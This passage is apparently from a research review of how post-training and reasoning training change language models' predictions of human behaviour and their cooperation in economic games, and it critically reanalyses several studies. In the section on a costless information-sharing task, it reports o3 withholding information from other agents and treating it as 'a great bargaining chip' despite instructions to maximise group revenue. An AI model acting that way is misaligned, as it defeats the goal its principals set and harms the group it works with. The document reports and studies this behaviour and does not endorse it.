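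The base models' lead was larger among larger models. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more. Base models also led at nearly every setting of the games. In negotiation, they won 26–2 when the buyer valued the product more than the seller, and 36–2 when the seller valued it more and no price could suit both. The one clear exception was bargaining in which the first proposer lost 20% of the value with each round of delay, where base models won only 10–7.

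### Single decisions and opening rounds

The same method gave the opposite result when people made isolated choices. One test used about 93,000 human decisions from 2,416 one-shot games, each with two players and two actions. Post-trained models predicted these decisions better than base models in 57 comparisons and worse in 14, and they led in all 12 types of game. Another test used 1,001 choices between two lotteries, with no other player involved, and post-trained models did better in 62 comparisons and worse in 28. On the lotteries, for example, the correlation with human choices was 0.19 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.67 for the Instruct version.

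The lottery result seems more reliable than the one for one-shot games, even though its ratio is smaller. In the researchers' list of correlations for individual pairs, every model falls between −0.13 and 0.16 on the one-shot games. That would mean no model predicted people's choices to any useful degree, which is hard to reconcile with a lead of 57–14. The list may use a different calculation, but until that is clear, the 4.1 to 1 ratio calls for some caution.

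Post-trained models also did better in the opening round of the long games, winning 61–32 in bargaining, 39–33 in negotiation and 30–23 in persuasion, although only the bargaining margin is too large to attribute to chance. From the second round on, base models won 82–4, 56–1 and 31–8. The players, rules and stakes are the same in the opening and later rounds, so the main difference is that the later rounds have a history.

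### Why post-training might have this effect

The researchers conclude that post-training gives models a normative bias, shifting their predictions toward what people approve of or what theory prescribes. This makes the predictions more accurate when people behave as the theory says, and less accurate when they bluff, retaliate or hold a grudge. As evidence, the researchers compared human choices and model predictions in one-shot games with each game's Nash equilibrium. The correlation with the equilibrium was 0.62 for human choices, and averaged 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models' predictions.

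They explain the bias with a standard result about preference optimisation. If training rewards approved responses but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, the best the model can do is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is the original probability of response x, r(x) is its reward and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model in place. Suppose a base model expects people to accept a stingy offer 60% of the time, and that the reward for accepting is 1 higher than for rejecting, with β at 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of acceptance by e², or about 7.4, which takes the forecast from 60% to 92%. A refusal that 40% of people would make has almost disappeared from the model's predictions.

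This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. It compares base models with their post-trained versions and skips the checkpoints in between, so it can't show whether preference optimisation or the supervised fine-tuning before it changed the predictions. The idea of a normative bias also covers both what people approve of and what game theory prescribes, which can differ. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, most people would approve of cooperating, but the theory prescribes defection. The equilibrium figures support only the part of the claim about theory.

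Part of the base models' lead may simply come from their skill at continuing patterns, since from the second round on, the prompt contains the person's earlier moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model could predict many people fairly well by expecting them to repeat their last move. Base models had no lead in the first three rounds of that game (12–20) but won 93–23 in the next four. Copying is a weaker explanation for their lead in bargaining and negotiation, where an acceptance ends the game. Any earlier responses in the prompt must therefore be rejections, and a model that only copied them would predict rejection every time.

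A general loss of ability is the least likely explanation, because it should have made the post-trained models do worse on the lotteries too.

### The format problem

Base models gave usable forecasts only when the prompt led them to a decision word. The researchers tried 14 versions of the prompt, and four failed. When the prompt ended in "Answer:" or "I", the share of probability on decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%, because such a text can continue in many other ways. "The decision is:" did slightly better, but too few pairs passed the filters for a comparison. The version with only the numbers and no dialogue also failed.

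Base models still predicted human players better than post-trained models in the ten prompt versions that worked. Some versions included instructions to predict what a participant had decided, take an outside observer's view, or answer as someone selfish, fair-minded or emotional. Another swapped the order of "accept" and "reject". So the difference isn't merely due to post-trained models treating the question as one about their own choice, at least if an instruction is enough to correct that misreading.

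Post-trained models can also fail to answer in the expected format. In persuasion, several of Google's Gemma models assigned less than 10% of their probability to the decision words after post-training, while their base versions had assigned 70% or more. A test that ignored this would have recorded a large loss of predictive skill, when the models may only have been phrasing their answers differently.

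Researchers face the same difficulty outside games. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, has base models choose between answers by the probability of each one, adjusted for length, and lets instruction-tuned models write their answers out. This gives each kind of model a task it can do, but it means the two kinds are compared using different methods. The 120-pair experiment avoids that by reading probabilities from both. However, it takes the forecast before a post-trained model has had any chance to reason, and many people would let the model reason first.

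### Psych-201 and Centaur

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with much more human data. It assembles Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. It scores each model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually did, so lower scores are better. Unlike correlation, this score penalises a model for being confidently wrong.

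Post-trained models scored worse than their base versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values), averaged 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. By convention even 0.2 is a small effect, so these losses are slight.

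The gap has grown with each generation of Qwen models. For instruction tuning, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also got better at predicting people over this period, so the later models had more predictive ability to begin with and lost more of it in post-training.

Binz and colleagues found that overconfidence is not the only reason post-trained models predict human choices worse than base models. Post-trained models' single most likely answer also matched the human answer less often, which overconfidence alone would not cause. Putting the prompts in each model's usual chat format made the post-trained models' scores worse. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results made almost no difference to predictions about that individual, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

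Most of Psych-201 does not involve strategy. It has many learning tasks, gambles and judgments about language, and the gap was widest for language and reasoning. The few economic games include Akata and colleagues' repeated games and the collection of one-shot games that the 120-pair experiment used, so the two sets of evidence overlap.

The two studies also seem to disagree. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choice and economic games, while in the other experiment post-trained models predicted lotteries and one-shot games better than base models did. The most likely reason is that a Psych-201 transcript covers a participant's whole session, so even a choice between two gambles follows a record of that person's earlier choices, which is what favoured base models in the long games. The different scoring may also contribute.

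Fine-tuning on human behaviour can also make a model more like people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues describe Centaur, which they made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on data from 160 experiments with about 60,000 participants. They used a form of LoRA that added 0.15% to the model's parameters, and trained it to predict only the words that recorded a human response. On participants it had not seen, average log loss fell from 0.58 to 0.44, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the choice a participant made from 56% to 64%. On Psych-201 tasks that were absent from its training, Centaur improved on the model it was fine-tuned from by d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. This gain is about twice the size of the usual decline from post-training. It suggests that the decline comes from what post-training aims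 at, since further training doesn't always cause one.

### Predicting a move and choosing one

None of this directly measures how a model plays. A model's skill at predicting a person's next move doesn't guarantee skill at choosing its own, or vice versa.

A model can predict a person's next choice accurately and still fail to behave like that person when it plays by itself. Suppose someone chooses option A for 55 rounds, notices that B now gives higher rewards, and chooses B for the remaining 45. A rule that predicts the person will always repeat their last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. If the rule plays by itself and starts with A, it repeats its own last choice and never switches to B. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a rule of this kind to explain why they tested Centaur both on predicting people's next choices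 and on playing by itself.

In Namazova and colleagues' main task, one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct did. When the models played the task themselves, each working from its own earlier choices and results, Centaur adapted less well to the swap than Llama, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that had been better before the swap until the end. Centaur's developers had earlier let it play other tasks by itself and found that it played much like people, including in a task that tests whether players explore more when they have more rounds left. Namazova and colleagues also used that task but did not find the human pattern. The two groups' results disagree about how well Centaur imitates people, but the swap task shows that a model can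 predict choices better than another model and still play worse.

Much of the difference between forecasting and playing comes from whose past moves are in the prompt. When a model forecasts a person's moves, each new prompt includes what the person actually did, which corrects any earlier mistake. When the model plays, the prompt fills with its own moves, so an odd early choice becomes part of the pattern it continues.

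Models that represent their opponent accurately may still not act on that information. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes to read facts about a game, such as how often the opponent picks each action, from the internal activity of three instruction-tuned models. In four of five tests, the probes' readings were more accurate than the models' own answers. Choosing the best response to these readings would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. Base versions showed a similar pattern, so post-training probably didn't create the gap between the information models encode and how they act.

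These results are only indirect evidence of how models themselves tend to play. They make it likely that post-training changes what a model expects people to do once there are earlier moves to respond to, and a player's expectations can affect its moves. But a base model could correctly predict retaliation without ever retaliating itself, and a post-trained model that expects too little retaliation could still play aggressively.

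### Forecasting a negotiation with a post-trained model

If a company asks an assistant how customers will respond to an offer, the assistant may forecast the first reply as well as a base model or better. It is likely to do worse than a base model on later replies, which decide whether the talks end in a deal. Where a base version is available, it is the better tool for forecasting these talks, provided that the prompt includes the full dialogue and leads to a clear decision word. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely release base versions, and nobody has compared the two versions in models of that size.

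Even the better predictor is weak. In negotiation, a qualifying model reached a correlation of 0.4 with human decisions in only three of the 120 pairs, and none reached 0.5. Correlations of this size can help rank offers by how likely people are to accept them, but a forecast about any one customer is unreliable.

Whether a base or post-trained model predicts people better also depends on how it is asked. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 survey questions about the economy. When the models answered as individual respondents, the base models' answers came closer to the real spread of opinion. When the models estimated what share of people would give each answer, the post-trained models were generally more accurate. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo pair, the base model's error was 0.44 on the first task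 and 0.46 on the second, while the post-trained model's error fell from 0.64 to 0.35. If this carries over to bargaining, a user of a post-trained model would do better to ask what share of buyers would accept a price of 70 than to have the model play a hundred buyers. That remains a guess, because survey respondents have no opponent and no earlier moves to respond to.

Simulating the negotiation with two assistants is riskier still. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators anchored at about $230,000, the midpoint between the two sides' reservation prices, and usually settled there. Every model playing the buyer anchored at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. These were small, older OpenAI models, but a simulation built on them would have mispredicted how the talks opened.

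A realistic average can hide errors of this kind. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of people and groups of language models earned similar total surplus from bargaining. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. A forecaster who relied on the models because the totals matched would have badly underestimated how often people refuse proposals.

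A small sample of real decisions can correct much of this error. Suppose a model predicts that people will accept 70% of 1,000 possible offers. A company makes 100 of those offers, picked at random, to real customers, who accept 60% of them. The model had predicted 72% for those 100, so subtracting the 12-point error from 70% gives an estimate of 58% for the full set. The correction works whichever way post-training has shifted the model's predictions, but the sample has to come from the same stage of the talks as the forecast, since the error in round one may be quite different from the error in round five.

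## Finished commercial models compared: reasoning training and successive releases

Outsiders lack access to earlier checkpoints of commercial models, so they mostly compare a finished reasoning model with an ordinary one, or a new release with its predecessor. Reasoning models are trained, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In several studies, they cooperate much less than ordinary models. Cooperation has also changed a lot between releases, falling in OpenAI's small models and rising in Google's. Unlike the checkpoint comparisons, these studies can't isolate the effect of training, so the differences are much better established than their causes.

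### A public goods game with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game that economists had earlier run with people. Each round, a player first joins one of two groups, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool, which is multiplied by 1.6. In one of the groups, members can then spend up to 20 more tokens on sanctions. Each token spent either gives another member one token or takes three away.

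When all seven players are in one group, each token a player contributes returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of a token to that player. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. The prompt gave the rules but no goal, included the last five rounds and required a justification for each decision. The first four models in the table are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. A free rider is a player who contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

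| Model | Tokens contributed (of 20) | Joined the sanctioning group | Free riders | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
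| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Llama-3.3-70B gave 94% of its tokens, and the four ordinary models averaged 77%. The five reasoning set-ups averaged 48%, ranging from 27% to 63%. o3-mini gave more when it reasoned longer. This is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, but the high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the figure for o1-preview.

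Contributing more did not always mean earning more. Without sanctions, players who contribute an average of c tokens each earn an average of 40 + 0.6c. For GPT-4o the formula gives 48.2, almost exactly what it earned. For o3-mini at high effort it gives 47.5, but the players earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. A reward only moves a token from one player to another, so punishments must account for the missing ten tokens a round. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the original experiment, who contributed 18.3 tokens on average, punished more often than they rewarded.

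The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the justifications into 15 categories. The ordinary models cited cooperation in 92% of their contribution decisions and free-riding in 0.1%. Players whose contributions declined over time, as o1-mini's did, cited cooperation in 28%, free-riding in 28% and equilibrium play in 36%. But when choosing a group, both kinds of player mentioned maximising their payoff about 94% of the time.

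Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini disagreed partly about which choice would earn more. In one justification, Llama-3.3-70B wrote that contributing 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own. This is wrong unless other members respond with rewards, because most of each contributed token goes to them. Some of the cooperation that reasoning appears to remove may therefore have rested on a mistake about the rules. But better calculation doesn't fully explain o1-mini's behavior. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 reduces the loss from contributing, yet o1-mini's contributions fell from 27% of its tokens to 7%. Its free-riding also fell from 69% to 46% when the game was presented as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B contributed at least 85% of its tokens in every variant. Each variant was run only once.

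### Longer reasoning in an unchanged model

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, varied how much a single model, GPT-4o, reasoned in a one-round public goods game with three other players. Each player either kept 100 points or contributed them, and the experimenters doubled the contributions and split them four ways, so a contributor got back 50 of its own 100 points. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Having it write five or six reasoning steps first lowered its cooperation rate by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. Having it reflect on its first answer and then answer again lowered cooperation by 58%.

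Training can't explain these drops, because the model's parameters never changed. Random noise can't either, because it would pull the rate towards 50% but not below it. The steps GPT-4o wrote may explain much of the decline. In the example that Li and Shirado describe, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, a goal the prompt had not set. The reflection result is less informative, because a request to reconsider can push a model away from its first answer, and GPT-4o had nearly always said it would cooperate.

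Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of finished models. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated. For the dictator game, it instead gives the average share of 100 points that the model gave to a partner who had none and no say in the split. The left-hand figure in each cell is for the model without reasoning.

| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Dictator game |
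|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41 → 32 |

The prompts always listed cooperation as Option A, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A at least 96% of the time in all four games with two options, including two in which Option A meant paying to punish someone. Its apparent generosity may be a tendency to pick the first option, which also affected several of the base models. GPT-4o did not have this tendency, since it chose Option B 87% of the time in one of the punishment games. In the dictator game, which has no options to list, all four reasoning versions gave less, by 8 to 21 points.

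In a further test, GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds in groups of four, some mixed and some with only one model. Groups of GPT-4o alone gained 3,932 points and groups of o1 alone gained 740. These seem to be the points created by cooperation, since each contribution adds 100 and four players can therefore add at most 4,000 in ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, and groups with two of each ended with a cooperation rate below 50%. A user who switched to o1 would therefore have gained while the others still used GPT-4o, but would have been worse off once they had all switched.

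### Reasoning training or the act of reasoning

In the Claude pair, switching on thinking in the same model lowered cooperation by 4 and 6 points in the two dilemmas. Cooperation fell by 76 to 98 points in the OpenAI and Google pairs, where the two models also had different training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found similarly small effects in repeated games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% and 26.5% of the time. Both versions wrote some text as they decided, so the comparison tests the effect of extra reasoning, not of reasoning versus none.

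In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues also told models to give only their choice. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B, which are not reasoning models, then almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, however many past rounds they could see. The cooperation rate of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, still fell from 97% with two rounds visible to 25% with 80, nearly the same decline as when it wrote out its reasoning. Its developer built it to reason before answering, so it may have reasoned despite the instruction.

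Reasoning alone can lower cooperation, as it did in GPT-4o, but the size of the effect depends on the model. One explanation fits most of these results: reasoning helps a model pursue whatever it takes the task to be. Neither public goods experiment gave the players a goal, so a model trained at length on problems with a right answer may treat the game as another such problem and look for the move that scores the most points. GPT-4o also does this if it has to write enough reasoning steps, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperates after thinking at length. Li and Shirado guess instead that reasoning techniques keep a win-or-lose approach from their origins in programs for games such as poker, but they don't test this.

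If an unstated goal were the whole problem, a clear instruction to serve the group should restore cooperation.

### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave that instruction in a setting where helping others never reduced an agent's own revenue. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds at an imaginary company. Each starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each needing four pieces. Agents can ask each other for pieces and send as many as they like, and the sender keeps its copy. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. The best policy is to ask for every piece needed, answer every request and submit each task once it is complete. A simple program following this policy finishes 204 tasks.

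To find out why models fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. An agent with automatic requests only has to answer other agents and submit its tasks, while one with automatic replies only has to make requests and submit. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the program's 204. The last column shows the share of the agents' private notes that mention withholding information, using it as leverage or putting their own tasks first.

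| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Notes on withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 8.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 0.1 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 39.3 |
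| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 0.3 |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when replies were automatic, so it could handle the asking and submitting. It did badly whenever it had to answer others. In its notes, o3 often treated information as something to trade, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Withholding information earned o3 nothing, and the instructions named the group's revenue as the aim, so neither self-interest nor a missing goal can explain this behaviour.

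The evidence that o3-mini withheld information is much weaker. In normal play it answered 95% of requests and hardly ever mentioned withholding in its notes. Automatic requests should have made its work easier, yet its output fell from 50% to 17% of the maximum. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had every piece, down from 95%. Failing to submit a finished task doesn't deprive anyone else of information, so it is more likely that o3-mini couldn't keep up with the number of automatic requests. The same explanation applies in part to o3, which submitted 43% of its finished tasks in that condition, so its notes are better evidence of withholding than its score.

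Small changes to the set-up had large effects. Paying the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output and raised GPT-5-mini's by 75%. Spelling out the three steps of the best policy raised o3's output by 83% and GPT-5-mini's by 99%. Hiding the other agents' revenues raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

Yadav and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's output and its rating for general ability (a correlation of 0.16 across eight models). The best performer, Gemini-2.5-Pro, is a reasoning model, so training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it withhold help. But something in o3's training seems to have led it to bargain where there was nothing to bargain over.

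### Twenty-five models from seven developers

Affonso's study is much broader. It covers 25 models and 38 games, with 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Most games last ten rounds, and the players know this from the start. The prompts use neutral letters for the options and shuffle both the letters and their order, which guards against the first-option habit. Ten of the games count towards the cooperation rate, among them four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a shared resource. (The paper sometimes labels the combined rate as a prisoner's dilemma rate.)

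The models played much alike in games of coordination and competition. Their coordination scores range from 0.62 to 0.85. Their scores for strategic depth, which measures how many steps ahead a player reasons, range from 0.54 to 0.90. Cooperation rates vary much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls this a 48-fold difference, but the ratio is large mainly because the lowest rate is close to zero. The standard deviation divided by the mean is a fairer comparison. It is 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic depth and about 0.5 for cooperation.

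The paper reports that the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's series of small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. The OpenAI series starts with a "mini" model and ends with a "nano" model, the smallest size available. Separating the sizes gives the following rates, in percent.

| Series | Cooperation rate, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI mini | GPT-4o 50.3, GPT-4.1 38.5, GPT-5 6.3 |
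| OpenAI nano | GPT-4.1 15.1, GPT-5 1.5 |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7, GPT-5.3 23.0, GPT-5.4 48.4 |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3, Gemini 2.5 28.5, Gemini 3 56.8 |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2, Gemini 3.1 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5 69.0, 4.6 70.9 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 70.4, 4.6 71.5 |

Within the mini series, cooperation still falls to an eighth of its earlier level between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, while defection less than doubles, from 50% to 94%. Affonso warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but that figure compares the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

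Neither company's trend continues in its larger models. GPT-5.4 regains most of what GPT-5.3 had lost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 20 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro. These larger models played far fewer games, but in both cases the 95% intervals don't overlap.

GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 11% of the time after its partner cooperated, compared with 67% for GPT-4o Mini, so its low cooperation rate isn't just a reaction to hostile partners. Three successive generations of Gemini Flash returned a partner's cooperation 13%, 54% and 84% of the time. The latest, Gemini 3 Flash, was also the least forgiving of the three, cooperating just 0.3% of the time after its partner defected.

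In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after any round, and higher-scoring strategies gained copies in the next phase. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these styles distinctive and persistent "strategic fingerprints".

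Affonso's study also tested the newer pair of models from Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o Mini was again the more cooperative, with a cooperation rate of 50% against 29%. The order reverses among later releases, with GPT-5 Mini cooperating 6% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57%. Payne and Alloui-Cros also found Claude 3 Haiku the most forgiving of three models, but the Claude models in Affonso's study cooperated after a defection only 4% to 9% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-4o Mini. These tendencies seem to be specific to particular models rather than shared by all of a company's models.

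### Three ways of ending a game

Affonso found three patterns in how models play when they know which round is the last. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated every time in round one and still did so 56% to 59% of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one, 54% in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

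Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were within two points of each other in round nine. A test that stopped there, or one with no announced ending, could have failed to show the difference between them.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, and describes the Gemini pattern as building trust to exploit it. Simpler explanations fit equally well. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 5% after its partner defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. A player that copies its partner and ignores the approaching end would also keep cooperating in round ten. Affonso accepts that the Claude models may not be applying the end-of-game reasoning. For Gemini 3 Pro, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth is the highest-scoring reply to tit-for-tat, and a player can work that out from the rules without any plan to betray. GPT-4.1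 has nearly the same pattern, with cooperation falling from 47% in round nine to 1.5% in round ten.

Whether the Claude models cooperate also depends on the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened all of these games by cooperating, but it defected almost every time in the one-shot dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues, where it was prompted to maximise its own points.

### Cooperation and bargaining demands

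Affonso also reports that cooperative models don't make lower demands when they bargain. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens. If the demands total 100 or less, each player gets the share they demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. When models played each other, their average demands were between 32% and 51%, whatever their cooperation rates, and Affonso concludes that cooperation and bargaining toughness are separate traits.

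If a model's tendency to cooperate is unrelated to how much it demands, a prisoner's dilemma score can't replace a test of how an agent will negotiate a price. But the evidence that they are unrelated is thin. The paper gives no correlation between the two measures. Only 16 of the models played each other, and those 16 don't include the four Claude models that cooperated around 70% of the time. The paper also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% of the tokens and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests that the two traits may be connected. Demanding a share of 100 tokens is also far simpler than a negotiation with offers, arguments and hidden reservation prices.

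### Provider, size and training change together

Affonso calls the provider the dominant predictor of cooperation and attributes the differences mainly to post-training, arguing that all the developers pretrain on similar text. The published rates give limited support for the first claim, because model size predicts cooperation at least as well as provider does. Grouping the 25 models by provider accounts for about 40% of the variance in their cooperation rates, but seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average by chance. Separating the nine larger models from the other 16 accounts for 36%, while a random split would account for about 4%.

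That split is hard to interpret too, because the larger models took a different test. The 16 smaller models played each other as well as scripted opponents, with five trials of each pairing. The nine larger ones met only scripted opponents, once each. Most models return cooperation, so the mix of partners affects their rates. Claude Haiku 4.5's partners had cooperated in the previous round 50% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6's 72% of the time. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after cooperation and 5.1% after defection. With Opus's mix of partner moves, its rate after the first round would have been

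0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1 ≈ 51%,

instead of 37%. That would close 14 points of the 32-point gap between the two models. Some of the better mix was Opus's own doing, since cooperating keeps a tit-for-tat partner cooperating, so the test accounts for less than the full 14 points. The comparisons within each series in the table of releases avoid this problem, because every series stays within one version of the test.

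Even within a series, a new release can change the pretraining data, model size and post-training at once. Reasoning may partly explain why cooperation fell in OpenAI's mini models, since GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano reason before answering by default, unlike earlier models in their series. Affonso doesn't report how much reasoning effort the two models used. But Google added reasoning to its Flash models over the same period and their cooperation rose, so reasoning can't fully explain the changes between releases.

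The case for post-training's influence rests partly on how similar the Claude models' written reasoning is. Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. Affonso suggests that the similarity may come from constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles, but acknowledges that comparing finished models can't identify the cause. The two Haiku models, also from Anthropic, cooperated 30 points less than the larger Claude models.

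Comparisons of later releases also have difficulty isolating the effect of reasoning training. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and Claude 3.5, which it calls non-reasoning models, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6, which it calls reasoning models. It acknowledges that training data, RLHF, scale and safety tuning also changed between the two groups. A developer could separate the effect of reasoning training from these other changes by testing its own checkpoints from a single release, before and after that training, with the same partners and prompts.

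## Supervised fine-tuning toward a chosen utility function

The effect of training is easier to isolate when researchers fine-tune one model toward a stated goal and test it before and after. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They defined two utility functions, formulas that score every strategy a player could adopt, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the best choices under each. Because the functions specify those choices in advance, anyone can check each copy's play against them. In the game used for training, the copy trained on the self-interested function matched it when moving second but not when moving first. In other games, that copy often failed to match the function, and in one its play was further from the target than untuned GPT-4o's.

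### Two functions and one worked game

The training game is a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each player is equally likely to go first, so a full strategy has three parts: what to do as first mover, how to reply to cooperation, and how to reply to defection. Strategies are written in that order, with 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so 1|1|0 means cooperating when moving first and copying the other player when moving second.

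*Homo economicus* cares only about its own points:

u(x) = Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) · π(ζ)

Here x is the player's strategy, ŷ is what it believes others do, ζ runs over the possible courses of the game, η is the probability of each course and π is the player's own points. *Homo moralis*, a type from economic theory, adds a second term:

u(x) = (1 − κ) Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) · π(ζ) + κ Σ η(x, x, ζ) · π(ζ)

The second sum is what the player would earn if the other side also used strategy x. Economists call this a Kantian concern, after Kant's principle of acting only on rules that everyone could follow. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5, which gives the two sums equal weight. For both types, they fixed the beliefs at averages from an experiment with people: 33% of first movers cooperate, 28% of second movers cooperate after the first mover cooperates, and 11% of second movers cooperate after a defection.

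One of the paper's examples has payoffs T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. As second mover, *homo economicus* defects whatever the first mover does, because 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. As first mover, it expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates, which makes its full strategy 1|0|0.

*Homo moralis* would give up some points to return cooperation:

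| Strategy | Own expected points | Points if both play it | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1\|0\|0 | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| 1\|1\|0 | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |

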